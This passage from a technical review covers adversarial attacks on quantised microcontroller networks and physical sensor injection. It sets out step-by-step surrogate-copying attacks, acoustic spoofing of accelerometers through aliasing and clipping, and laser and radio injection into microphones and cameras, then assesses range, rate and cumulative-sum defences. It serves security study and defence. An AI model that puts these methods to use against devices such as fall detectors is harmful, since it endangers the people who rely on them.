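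Costa and Pinto offer a second explanation for poor transfer, which is that quantisation changes the direction of the gradient. They converted the quantised networks back to float and measured the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of the original networks. A value of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the coffee networks the similarity was 0.99. For CIFAR-10 and the person detector it was 0.00, even with 16 bits.

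Transferred AutoAttack cut the int8 person detector's accuracy from 91.0% to 2.2%, even though the measured similarity between its gradient and the float network's was zero. If that zero could be taken at face value, the float gradient would be almost useless for attacking the quantised network, and a transferred attack would do about as much damage as random noise. In the linear detector, it would be like using a surrogate with the right sign at 150 of the 300 positions and the wrong sign at the other 150, so that the changes cancelled. The coffee network, whose similarity was nearly perfect, kept 9.5% accuracy under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the curves for projected gradient descent on the float and 16-bit networks coincided across the whole range of budgets.

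Both results could hold for a few reasons. The gradient at an unaltered image can be tiny and erratic when the network's confidence in its label is very high, while a many-step attack may follow a broader slope that the two networks share. The conversion back to float may also have introduced an error, since it would be surprising if rounding to 16 bits, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points, rotated the gradient by 90 degrees. Whatever the reason, a designer shouldn't treat low gradient similarity as evidence that attacks won't transfer.

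### Copying a network from the outside

All these transfers started from the float network the manufacturer trained, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker can do without it. They also attacked CIFAR-10 and person-detection networks, assuming the attacker can see only the winning label.

The attack has three steps:

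1. Send 50,000 images to the device and record the label it gives each one.
2. Use these pairs of images and labels to train a float surrogate, starting from a larger network that someone has already trained on a big public image collection.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent on the surrogate, and send the altered images to the device.

For the first step, the attacker needs temporary physical access to the electronics. The attacker replaces the camera with a second microcontroller, which feeds images straight into the sensor interface and reads the network's output label from a pin. The attacker doesn't have to read the device's memory or know the network's architecture, although the researchers assume the attacker knows the network uses eight-bit integers.

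On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the int8 network on about 83% of images. With a budget of 8/255, or eight brightness levels, projected gradient descent reduced the int8 network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The fast gradient sign method reduced it to 50.0%.

The person detector held up much better. Its accuracy started at 86.1% and fell by 12.7 points with the fast gradient sign method and 10.4 with projected gradient descent. This seems to be because the surrogates were poor copies of the target. They labelled only 70% to 72% of images correctly, about 14 points less than the target. They agreed with the target on roughly 80% of images, but this is less impressive with two classes than with ten, because two networks guessing at random would agree half the time. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest instead that a two-class task is harder to attack because it has a single border and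 no other wrong classes nearby. But AutoAttack reduced a person detector to 2.2% with an eighth of the budget when the surrogate was the original float network.

The time needed for the 50,000 queries depends on the board. The researchers estimated it for three STMicroelectronics development boards by measuring the average time per query over 1,000 queries and multiplying by 50,000.

| Board | CIFAR-10 | Person detection |
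|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

The fastest board takes the same time for both tasks because the camera delivers at most 30 images a second, and 50,000 images at that rate take 28 minutes. The fall detector needs a two-second window for each query, so 50,000 queries would take almost 28 hours if the sensor interface ran at its normal speed.

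Huckelberry and colleagues compare these times with 67.8 hours on the slowest board and 9.3 hours on the fastest for the L∞ Square Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 1,000 queries each. A single image would take about four minutes on the slowest board. Copying the network saves queries only if the attacker wants to alter more than 50 images, but after that each new image needs no more queries.

The attacker in this experiment also had a considerable advantage, because the 50,000 images came from the target's own training set. A network usually labels its training images correctly, so the device's answers were probably close to the dataset's public labels. An attacker with that dataset might have trained a similar surrogate without querying the device. Someone attacking a commercial product would have to collect other images, and the surrogate could be worse.

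An attacker who has to keep feeding images into the interface gains little from this because, as explained earlier, someone with that much control can probably falsify the label directly. The attack is more worrying if the attacker needs access only once. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a sticker for a licence plate or a pattern on clothing that an attacker could design with the surrogate and then use against every device of the same model. They didn't test one, and their results cover only digital changes made separately for each image.

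### Is the attack specific to quantised hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim that their attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised networks. Their results for float versions of the same networks don't support this.

| Accuracy lost | Int8 | Float |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | 47.3 points | 44.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 35.3 points | 33.7 points |
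| Person detection, projected gradient descent | 10.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Person detection, fast gradient sign method | 12.7 points | 11.0 points |

The int8 network lost more accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 2.7 points. With 1,000 test images, chance alone can shift an accuracy near 40% by about 1.5 points either way, so differences this small mean little. The researchers note that the CIFAR-10 curves largely overlap, and they attribute the small differences in person detection to randomness in the attacks.

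The claim that the new attack exploits a weakness specific to int8 networks rests on a comparison with other attacks. The L∞ Square Attack lowered a float CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 82.2 points and an int8 network's by only 5.2. The new attack is therefore less effective than the Square Attack on float and more effective on int8, but this is because the Square Attack's performance changes between the two networks while the new attack's stays almost the same. We would expect this from gradient masking, which hinders an attack that depends on the target's scores and has no effect on one that gets its gradients elsewhere. The experiment shows that a label-only attacker can get around the masking, but it doesn't reveal a weakness that float networks lack.

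The comparison also mixes different networks and attack budgets. Huckelberry and colleagues took the figures for the rival attacks from Costa and Pinto instead of running the attacks themselves. They state that the models were the same, but the int8 networks' clean accuracies were 85.3% and 87.5% on CIFAR-10, and 86.1% and 91.0% on person detection, so these were different trained networks. The new attack's budget let it change each value by up to 0.031, about twice the L∞ Square Attack's 0.015. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of its lead over the Square Attack on int8 comes from the better method and how much from the larger budget.

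The comparison also omits the transfer results from 2024, in which AutoAttack, using a much better surrogate, left an int8 CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.004. The two studies suggest that an int8 network gets more protection from the secrecy of its float original than from its arithmetic. A manufacturer who publishes the float version, or builds the product on a public network with few changes, loses most of that protection.

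### Fewer than eight bits

Before these studies, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) had tested whether much coarser rounding would help, in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*. They trained networks with one to four bits on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. In some networks they quantised only the weights, and in others they also quantised the activations, the values passed from one layer to the next.

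With one-bit weights and activations, the CIFAR-10 network kept 66% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, compared with 12% for the float network. But Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the one-bit network's accuracy to 11%. That attack worked because it used an approximate gradient, calculated as if the rounding steps weren't there. The one-bit network was also less accurate on clean inputs, at 79% compared with 89% for the float network.

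These experiments also suggest that the masking comes from quantising the activations. ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% on the float network and on every network in which only the weights were quantised. When the activations were quantised too, accuracy under ZOO stayed between 56% and 83% on CIFAR-10. Rounding the weights changes the network slightly, but its output still varies smoothly with the input. ZOO's estimates fail when the activations are rounded because the rounding puts steps into the output.

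Bernhard and colleagues also found poor transfer and nearly perpendicular gradients. Their result is less puzzling than the 2024 one because they trained each network separately instead of rounding one finished network to several precisions. They also found that raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack made the changes larger and improved transfer, except to or from networks with one-bit weights and activations. This improvement supports the idea that many transfers fail because the example is barely past the border.

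*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) presents a method for stopping quantisation from making perturbations worse. A perturbation too small to matter at the input can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of eight layers enlarges it by a factor of 1.5, it ends up about 25 times larger and may push many values into the next rounding step. As Costa and Pinto describe the method, it trains the network with quantisation in place and keeps the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow in the output, below 1. Small perturbations then stay small, and rounding is more likely to remove them. Lin, Gan and Han also combined the method with other defences, including adversarial training and a filter that reduces the number of colour levels in an image.

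## How can a physical stimulus falsify what the sensor reports?

Almost all the attacks described so far change numbers that the sensor has already produced. Someone standing near the wearer of the fall detector can't reach those numbers, but may be able to change what the accelerometer measures. In *WALNUT*, Trippel and colleagues used sound to change what accelerometers measured, without touching them.

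### Shaking the proof mass with sound

Anything that shifts an accelerometer's proof mass registers as acceleration. Sound waves push on the mass, usually far too weakly to matter. But the mass is on springs, so it has a resonant frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up, as they do on a playground swing. Most of the accelerometers in *WALNUT* resonated above 2,500 Hz (cycles a second). According to *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018), accelerometers usually resonate at audible frequencies, while gyroscopes, which measure rotation, often resonate above the range of human hearing. The wearer of a fall detector would therefore probably hear an attack on its accelerometer.

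The false movement simply adds to the real one:

measured acceleration = s(t) + A · cos(2πFt + φ)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, F is the frequency of the sound, φ is its phase (the point in its cycle where it starts) and A is the size of the false part, which is largest at resonance. Trippel and colleagues checked this by putting an accelerometer on a platform that vibrated at 70 Hz and switching a much higher tone on and off. The output was the sum of the two vibrations.

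A person can't move back and forth thousands of times a second, so the sensor's electronics should be able to filter out false signals that oscillate this fast. But a weak filter or an overloaded amplifier can let some of them through.

### A weak filter lets fast vibrations pass for slow ones

The low-pass filter should remove the false vibration before the converter takes its readings, but a real filter weakens vibrations only gradually as their frequency rises above its cutoff. If the sensor resonates too close to the cutoff, some of the vibration reaches the converter, which takes readings far too slowly to follow it.

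A converter that samples too slowly can record a fast vibration as a slow one, an effect called aliasing. If the converter takes 1,000 readings a second and the vibration is at 5,010 Hz, the vibration completes 5.01 cycles between readings. The five whole cycles don't change the reading, so each reading falls a hundredth of a cycle further along the wave than the one before. After 100 readings, or a tenth of a second, the readings have traced one complete wave, exactly as they would for a real 10 Hz vibration.

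| Vibration | Cycles between readings | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|
| 4,990 Hz | 4.99 | A 10 Hz wave |
| 5,000 Hz | 5.00 | A constant |
| 5,010 Hz | 5.01 | A 10 Hz wave |
| 5,250 Hz | 5.25 | A 250 Hz wave |

In general, a vibration of frequency F appears in the readings as a wave of frequency |ε|, where F = n·Fₛ + ε, Fₛ is the number of readings a second, and n is the whole number that brings ε closest to zero. (Here ε is a frequency, not the perturbation budget.) At the fall detector's 50 readings a second, a 5,002 Hz vibration would appear as a 2 Hz wave, roughly the rhythm of walking. Tu and colleagues point out that filtering the readings in software afterwards doesn't help, because by then the false wave lies in the same frequency range as real movement.

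The size of a false constant depends on where in the cycle the readings fall. It is A if they fall on the peaks and zero if they fall where the vibration crosses zero. The attacker doesn't know when the converter takes its readings, so they have to adjust the sound by trial and error while watching the output.

### An overloaded amplifier produces a steady offset

Designers typically choose an amplifier that can handle the largest acceleration in the sensor's specification. But sound at the mass's resonant frequency can move it further than the specification allows for, and the amplifier receives the resulting signal before the filter has weakened it. The amplifier then clips the peaks, sometimes more on one side than on the other.

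A vibration that swings evenly between −10 g and 10 g averages zero, and a good filter would remove it. Suppose the amplifier cuts off everything above 6 g but passes the entire negative half. The average is then about −0.78 g. The filter removes the fast vibration but keeps this average, because a filter that passes slow movements must also pass a steady value.

Clipping gives an attacker better control than aliasing does, because the offset doesn't depend on when the converter takes its readings and the attacker can set it through the volume. Louder sound loses more of its peaks, which moves the offset farther from zero. By changing the volume slowly, the attacker can give the readings almost any shape, although in this example the offset is always negative, so the attacker can only lower the readings on that axis.

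### Twenty accelerometers, a fitness tracker and a toy car

Trippel and colleagues tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They played loud tones from 10 cm away, stepping through frequencies from 2,000 to 30,000 Hz. They counted a model as vulnerable if a tone shifted the average or standard deviation of its readings by at least 0.1 g.

Fifteen models gave fluctuating readings, which an attacker can bias through aliasing. Thirteen gave a steady offset, which lets an attacker use clipping to control the readings more fully. Eleven models showed both effects and three showed neither. The two units of each model behaved alike, so an attacker can buy a device of the same model and practise on it.

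During these tests, the largest false reading was below 2 g for 15 of the 17 affected models. Such readings are well inside the fall detector's range of about ±4 g, and far above the budgets of 0.05 or 0.1 g in the earlier examples. After more careful tuning, readings from one of those 15 models swung between −5 g and 5 g.

As a demonstration, the researchers made the sensors' output trace the word "WALNUT". With aliasing, they could control the output of digital accelerometers for only one or two seconds, because the converters inside them didn't take readings at precise intervals. On analogue accelerometers connected to a more accurate converter, control lasted tens of seconds. An attacker using aliasing might therefore have time to fill only one of the fall detector's two-second windows. With clipping, control lasted as long as the sound did.

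They then attacked two finished products. They played a tone at a motionless fitness tracker for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps, enough to earn 21 points in a rewards programme. This attack needed no fine control because any fluctuating reading was enough. They also had a phone play a sound file through its own speaker while running an app that controls a toy car by tilt. The false readings drove the car forwards and backwards while the phone stayed still.

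A casing can partly protect a sensor, but not reliably. Trippel and colleagues compared a bare accelerometer with the same model inside two phones. The resonant frequency barely changed across the three. The largest false reading was 1.9 g for the bare sensor, 2 g in one phone and 0.4 g in the other.

Both products used simple rules. The tracker counted steps, and the car's app responded to tilt on one axis. *WALNUT* shows that sound can fill a window with false readings, but it didn't test how a neural network would label them. *Siren Song* (2025) builds on the same model of the attack and reports successful attacks on accelerometers in virtual- and augmented-reality headsets. The attacks targeted the headset's estimate of its position and orientation, which isn't a class label either.

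### Clock drift makes the false signal hard to hold

A converter's clock never runs at exactly its stated rate, and aliasing multiplies the error. Tu and colleagues showed that if the sampling rate drifts by ΔFₛ, the frequency of the false wave changes by −n·ΔFₛ. For the fall detector and a 5,000 Hz tone, n is 100. A drift from 50 to 50.01 readings a second, too small to matter in a recording of someone walking, therefore turns a false constant into a 1 Hz wave.

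In measurements on a phone's gyroscope, the multiple of the sampling rate closest to the resonance usually moved by less than 1 Hz over one or two minutes. Over three hours it varied by about 10 Hz, and it tended to fall as the phone ran, possibly because the phone warmed up. An attacker who found the right tone one day would therefore have to search for it again the next.

Tu and colleagues found two attacks that work when the false reading is a slow wave instead of a constant. In a Side-Swing attack, the attacker plays the sound loudly while the false reading points in the wanted direction, and quietly or not at all while it points the other way. In a Switching attack, the attacker moves the tone from just above a multiple of the sampling rate to just below it, or back again. This reverses the wave in mid-swing, keeping it on the same side of zero. In theory, the average false reading is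 32% of the peak with Side-Swing and 64% with Switching. Tests on two motionless phones gave 15% and 58%.

Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices tested, including self-balancing scooters, camera stabilisers and headsets, and gave the attacker control of 17, all through their gyroscopes. In the three devices where sound affected the accelerometer, it caused disruption but gave no control. One of the three was a soldering iron that goes to sleep when nobody moves it, and the sound woke it repeatedly and made its tip heat up. This suggests that a fall detector with only an accelerometer would be harder to control, although disruption may be enough to cause a false alarm.

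The attacks also depended on feedback. The attackers couldn't read the sensor, so they watched the device's motor or display and adjusted the sound by hand, usually for 10 to 60 seconds, before they had control. The fall detector gives no outward sign until the alarm goes off. A malicious app on the same device could avoid this problem. Tu and colleagues wrote a phone app that read the gyroscope, played the sound through the phone's speaker and corrected for drift automatically. It turned the heading on a navigation map by more than a full circle in about 30 seconds. The researchers tested only control and display systems, not a neural classifier.

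### Changing when the converter takes its readings

Aliasing works because the readings come at regular intervals, and Trippel and colleagues proposed two software defences that take advantage of this. One of them, randomised sampling, delays each reading by a random amount, up to one full cycle of the resonance. The readings then fall at random points in the false vibration, and a moving average over several of them cancels most of it. If A is 0.4 g, the typical error is about 0.28 g for one reading and 0.09 g for the average of ten. But ten of the fall detector's readings cover 0.2 seconds, so averaging would also blur a sudden impact unless the converter took extra readings in between.

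Out-of-phase sampling takes two readings half a cycle apart and averages them. If the true acceleration is 1.0 g and the sound adds 0.4 g to one reading, it subtracts 0.4 g from the other, and the readings of 1.4 g and 0.6 g average to 1.0 g. At 5,000 Hz the two readings are only 0.0001 seconds apart, so the wearer's real movement hardly changes between them. The cancellation is exact only at the frequency the designer planned for. If the attacker's tone is 10% higher, about 16% of the false vibration remains. This matters because some of the sensors in *WALNUT* resonated over a wide range of frequencies, or at several separate ones.

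To test the defences, the researchers used aliasing to make two analogue accelerometers report a false square wave. Their plots show that each defence weakened the wave, but the researchers give no figure for how much of it remained. Neither defence stops an attack that relies on clipping, because the amplifier produces the offset before the converter takes a reading.

Both defences also require software that controls the timing of the readings, which in practice means an analogue sensor with a separate converter. Only 2 of the 15 accelerometers vulnerable to biasing meet the paper's own requirements, and they are the two in the test, yet the paper concludes that the defences can protect all of them. The other 13 are digital, and digital accelerometers typically contain their own converter. An engineer who builds a fall detector around a digital accelerometer would have to rely on its manufacturer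 to include the defence.

Tu and colleagues add that random delays and averaging introduce small errors, which can build up in systems that sum their readings over a long time. They suggest varying the sampling rate instead, so that the attacker can't predict the frequency of the false wave.

The more thorough remedies are physical. A manufacturer can fit an amplifier with a wider range, put another filter in front of it, or stiffen the springs to move the resonance further from the filter's cutoff, though stiffer springs make the sensor less sensitive. Tu and colleagues cite tests on seven gyroscopes in which 12 mm of metal-fibre cloth reduced the false signal by 65% to 90%, though padding that thick is bulky for a device worn on a belt. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, suggest building several masses with different resonant frequencies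 into one accelerometer, so that any single tone leaves at least one of them undisturbed.

### Light on a microphone

A microphone has a thin diaphragm that moves with the air, but light can also move it. In an attack that Xiao and colleagues describe, the attacker varies the brightness of a laser beam in the pattern of a spoken command. The light heats part of the microphone, and the changes in heat produce movement that the microphone converts into a voltage, so the device records speech even in a silent room. The review gives a range of up to 25 metres, although at long range the attacker needs a stable mount, such as a tripod, to keep the beam on the microphone.

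For a keyword spotter, such a recording would be a false reading within the operating envelope, with ordinary volume and frequencies. The review rates attacks by range, cost, equipment size and required knowledge. These ratings don't measure how often a small keyword network would accept the injected word.

### Radio waves on a camera

With cameras, researchers have tested how the interference affects a neural network's output. The cable between an image sensor and its processor can act as an aerial, so radio waves of a suitable frequency add an unwanted voltage to the signal. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used radio waves to cover images with translucent bands of red, green and blue. They photographed 93 street scenes from a screen, with and without the interference, and ran the photographs through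 six object detectors, which are neural networks that find and label objects such as cars and people.

In the table, recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its detections that were correct.

| Detector | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.753 | 0.628 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.736 | 0.810 |
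| YOLOv10 | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.745 | 0.667 |
| YOLO11 | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.501 | 0.492 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.307 | 0.284 |

The four YOLO networks missed many more objects under attack, although YOLOv8's precision rose. Faster R-CNN's recall fell by only 0.007, which could easily be chance with 93 scenes, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a clear loss of performance in all six detectors. The YOLO networks were the smallest versions in their families and the other two detectors are much larger, so small networks may be more vulnerable to this interference. But the networks also differ in design, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. None of the six was a microcontroller network, and the antenna was about 5 cm from the cable.

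*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes interference at other frequencies that corrupts single pixels or makes the processor lose whole rows of the image. Each pixel in a colour sensor records only red, green or blue, and the processor works out the missing colours from the neighbouring pixels. When a row is lost, the processor uses the wrong neighbours, and coloured strips appear. Earlier experiments that both papers cite found that these strips can hide objects, create ones that aren't there, or change an object's label.

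The 2026 paper also proposes a way to detect the attack. Many image sensors have permanently covered pixels that the processor uses to calibrate black. Their values shouldn't depend on the scene, so an unusually high value suggests interference. If each disturbed row has a 90% chance of going undetected and the rows are independent, an attack that disturbs 50 rows has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of going undetected. But checking more rows also makes false alarms more likely. If ordinary noise sets off the detector in one row out of 1,000, a clean image with 480 rows causes a false alarm 38% of the time, so the threshold has to be strict.

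In tests on real sensors, the best result was an equal error rate of 2.7%, meaning that the detector missed 2.7% of attacks when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2.7% of clean images. At that threshold, a camera that checks one image a second would raise about 97 false alarms an hour. A device would probably need to detect several suspicious images in a row before reacting.

### From a false reading to a wrong label

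A false reading doesn't always produce a wrong label. Xiao and colleagues note that neural networks can tolerate noise and limited corruption, and that commands injected into a microphone with ultrasound don't easily pass a check of the speaker's identity.

Sound can change each reading it affects more than a calculated perturbation does and still move the score less. The simple linear detector has 300 weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Sound that adds a false constant of 1 g to one axis changes 100 readings. If the signs of their weights are random, the score typically moves by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. A calculated change of only 0.1 g at all 300 readings moves it by 0.01 × 300 × 0.1 = 0.3.

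An attacker with a loudspeaker doesn't have to exploit the network's weights, because a false 2 Hz wave may simply look like walking. Xiao and colleagues also describe attackers who search for the physical signal most likely to change a network's label, using gradients or repeated trials much as digital attackers do. This search is more restricted, because a tone has only a few settings to adjust. The experiments on microcontroller networks in the previous section changed only digital inputs, so they don't show how well such a search would work.

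### False readings without an attacker

Ordinary faults and conditions can have similar effects. A hard knock can saturate an accelerometer, and bright light can saturate an image sensor. Trippel and colleagues based their account of clipping partly on earlier engineering research into overloaded accelerometers, so a sensor bolted to a machine that vibrates near the sensor's resonant frequency could plausibly report a false offset without an attack.

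How the sensor is mounted also affects its readings. If the fall detector's clip is loose, every step adds a rattle that the training recordings don't contain. If the device rotates 90 degrees, the 1 g of gravity moves from one axis to another, and a person standing upright may look like someone lying down. Even a firmly mounted sensor can give wrong readings. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors in certain places on a computer's motherboard are inaccurate because of resonance in the system around them.

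Temperature changes the behaviour of amplifiers and other analogue circuits. Suppose an accelerometer's zero point shifts by 0.001 g per degree. A 40-degree drop from a warm room into the cold would then shift every reading by 0.04 g, slightly more than one of the fall detector's rounding steps. In the linear detector with random signs, this would move the score by about 0.007, which would change the label only if the window was already very close to the border. Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that uses heat directly, because heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to take effect.

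A stuck sensor is more dangerous. If an accelerometer freezes while the wearer is standing, it keeps reporting 1 g on one axis and zero on the other two. Each value is normal, but the network will probably label every window "still", and the detector will miss every fall until someone notices the fault.

Xiao and colleagues report that wrong sensor readings have been linked to factory explosions, plane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots. They cite these accidents as evidence that sensors need to be reliable, and don't attribute them to attackers or neural networks. The deliberate attacks on accelerometers, microphones and cameras described here were all researchers' experiments.

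## What do range and rate checks catch?

An accelerometer can report 9 g, jump by 8 g from one reading to the next, or freeze and repeat one value for hours. A few lines of code can catch all three before the readings reach the network. The same code lets through most small calculated perturbations and most false readings that drift slowly from the true values.

### Five checks

Write rᵢ for the i-th reading on one axis, in g, before quantisation. A window passes if it meets these conditions:

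- Range: L ≤ rᵢ ≤ U for every reading, where L and U are the lower and upper limits.
- Rate: |rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁| ≤ R for every pair of successive readings.
- Stuck value: max − min ≥ d, taken over the last m readings.
- End of scale: at most k readings in the window equal the sensor's own minimum or maximum.
- Agreement: |rᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ A, where r̂ᵢ is the value that another sensor or a law of physics predicts.

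Range and rate checks take very little computation. Comparing 300 readings with two limits takes 600 comparisons, and the rate check adds 297 subtractions and comparisons. By comparison, a first layer with 16 units needs 4,800 multiplications.

A running device can't compare its labels with the right answers because it doesn't have them. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) therefore lists indirect ways to detect errors, including comparing sensors, applying known physics and looking for inconsistency over time. The five checks are simple versions of these, applied to the readings instead of the network's output.

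### Setting the limits

The data sheet gives the sensor's range and noise. If the sensor measures only up to 4 g, it reports a 9 g knock as 4 g, so the knock can't exceed an upper limit of 4 g and shows up only in the count of readings at the end of the scale. The noise helps to set d, because it makes a working accelerometer's last digits change even when the sensor lies on a table, while a frozen one repeats the same value.

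Physics can rule out combinations of readings that look normal one at a time. Zero is an ordinary reading on any single axis. But if all three axes read zero for two seconds, the wearer has been in free fall for about 20 metres. When the wearer stands still, the three axes should combine to 1 g:

√(x² + y² + z²) ≈ 1 g

This holds however the device is turned, so it also works for a badly fitted clip.

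To set the rate limit, the designer needs recordings of genuine movement, including falls. The limit can be the largest change between consecutive readings, plus a margin. A limit based on 20 young volunteers may be wrong for an 85-year-old with a walking frame, so the check can have the same gaps as the training data.

All the checks have to run before quantisation, which turns 9 g into the same integer as 3.97 g. Quantisation can also trigger the stuck-value check on a healthy sensor. If the sensor's noise is about 0.005 g and one integer step is about 0.03 g, rounding can remove the noise and leave a constant reading.

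### Which windows still pass

Together, the checks define a set of admissible windows. An attack survives if its window stays in that set, so an attacker who knows the limits simply adds them to the problem:

maximise J(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ in the admissible set

Suppose the limits are ±4 g for each reading and 2 g between successive readings. The second limit is 64 integer steps, so once the attacker has chosen one reading, the next can take at most 129 values instead of 256. This reduces the number of possible windows from about 10⁷²² to at most 10⁶³⁴. The rate check therefore rules out all but a tiny fraction of windows, but still leaves the attacker far too many to test.

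The table shows what happens to the vertical axis when the wearer is standing still, so the true reading is 1 g. We assume the sensor can report 9 g.

| What happens | Most extreme reading | Largest change between readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knock of 9 g for one reading | 9 g | 8 g | Fails both checks |
| A calculated perturbation of 0.1 g | 1.1 g | 0.2 g | Passes |
| An injected offset that grows to −0.78 g over two seconds | 0.22 g | 0.008 g | Passes |
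| An injected 2 Hz wave of 1 g | 2 g | 0.25 g | Passes |
| An injected 24 Hz wave of 1.5 g | 2.5 g | 3 g | Fails the rate check |

A calculated perturbation with an L∞ budget of 0.1 g can change the difference between consecutive readings by at most 0.2 g, by raising one and lowering the other. It can therefore exceed the rate check's 2 g limit only where the genuine difference is already above 1.8 g. The attacker can avoid exceeding the limit there by shifting both readings in the same direction. In the simple linear detector, this reduces the largest possible shift in the output from 0.3 to 0.298.

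Tightening the rate limit doesn't help much. A limit below 0.2 g would catch some of these perturbations, but it would also reject real movement. At 2 Hz, about the rhythm of walking, a movement of 1 g changes by up to 0.25 g between readings.

The rate check restricts sound attacks by ruling out large waves that oscillate quickly, but an attacker trying to imitate walking would want a slow wave. A 2 Hz wave would have to reach about 8 g to break the rate limit, and it would break the range limit first.

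The 1 g rule is better at catching the slow offset. An offset of −0.78 g on the vertical axis reduces the total to 0.22 g, and the same offset on a horizontal axis raises it to about 1.27 g. If the designer allows an error of 0.1 g, the rule catches both. But an attacker who knows the tolerance can still hide an offset of up to 0.1 g on the vertical axis, or 0.46 g on a horizontal one, where it adds less to the total. The rule also stops working when the wearer moves.

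A second accelerometer with a different resonant frequency would make a good cross-check, for the same reason that Xiao and colleagues suggest using several masses. If a tone adds 0.8 g to only one sensor's reading, a check that the two readings agree to within 0.3 g catches it. Someone who shakes the whole device moves both sensors together, so their readings would still agree.

### Adding up small errors

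The rate check compares each reading with a very crude prediction, the previous reading. Engineers can often make better predictions for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and generators, because they can model the equipment. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of using the prediction error eₖ = rₖ − r̂ₖ.

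A single-reading test raises an alarm if |eₖ| ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. It has no memory, so an error just below the threshold can continue forever. A cumulative test adds the errors up:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |eₖ| − b), starting from S₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds its threshold, then resets S to zero. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average error in normal operation, so S keeps falling back towards zero unless something is wrong.

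If the fall detector's wearer is standing still and there is no noise, an injected offset of 0.15 g never sets off a single-reading test with a threshold of 0.2 g. A cumulative test with b = 0.05 g and a threshold of 0.5 g adds 0.10 g to S for every reading and raises the alarm on the sixth, after 0.12 seconds. An attacker who knows these settings can falsify one reading by 0.55 g, which brings S up to the threshold. After that, they can falsify each reading by no more than 0.05 g without raising the alarm, compared with almost 0.2 g under the single-reading test.

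The cumulative test therefore reduces the largest perturbation the attacker can use to 0.05 g. If the attacker can set all 300 readings separately, a calculated perturbation of that size still shifts the linear detector's score by 0.15.

### What attackers managed in control systems

Urbina and colleagues first tested attacks that were not designed to avoid the alarm. They used a room-sized water treatment plant in which a pump adds acid to keep the pH near 7. When they falsified the pH readings so that the pump kept running, both tests raised the alarm. When they kept the pump running despite "off" commands and falsely reported it as off, only the cumulative test raised it. They also tried several random attacks, and the cumulative test detected them all.

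The researchers argue that a detection rate of 100% is not conclusive. They assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the alarm. By definition, this attacker is never detected, so they measured how much damage the attacker can do per unit of time and compared it with the average time between false alarms.

In one experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by making the reported water level rise more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker needs a gap of 0.3 m between the two levels. The researchers tried 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test prevented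 any spill at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

The 170-minute figure comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it rests on only about three false alarms. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable in a plant with operators. A fall detector with the same rate would raise eight or nine false alarms a day.

The defence did less well in the pH experiment. Given enough time, the attacker could always push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's filters and pipes. The most detailed of three models only slowed the attack, which took more than five minutes, compared with less than three for the other two.

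The researchers also recorded data from a working water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. They had no equations for the equipment, so they predicted each signal from its own recent values. The cumulative test again left the attacker less room. Using a second, closely correlated signal to help with the prediction left even less, as long as the attacker falsified only one of the two.

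These results favour cumulative tests and cross-sensor checks, but a fall detector will probably benefit less from them. The water level can be calculated from the flow in and the flow out, but nobody can write such an equation for a person getting out of a chair. In a simulated power grid, models that also used the commands sent to the equipment limited the attacker about ten times better than models that used only past readings. The fall detector has no record of what its wearer intends to do, so its predictions will often be wrong while the wearer is moving. The thresholds and b therefore have to be large, which lets the attacker make larger changes without being detected.

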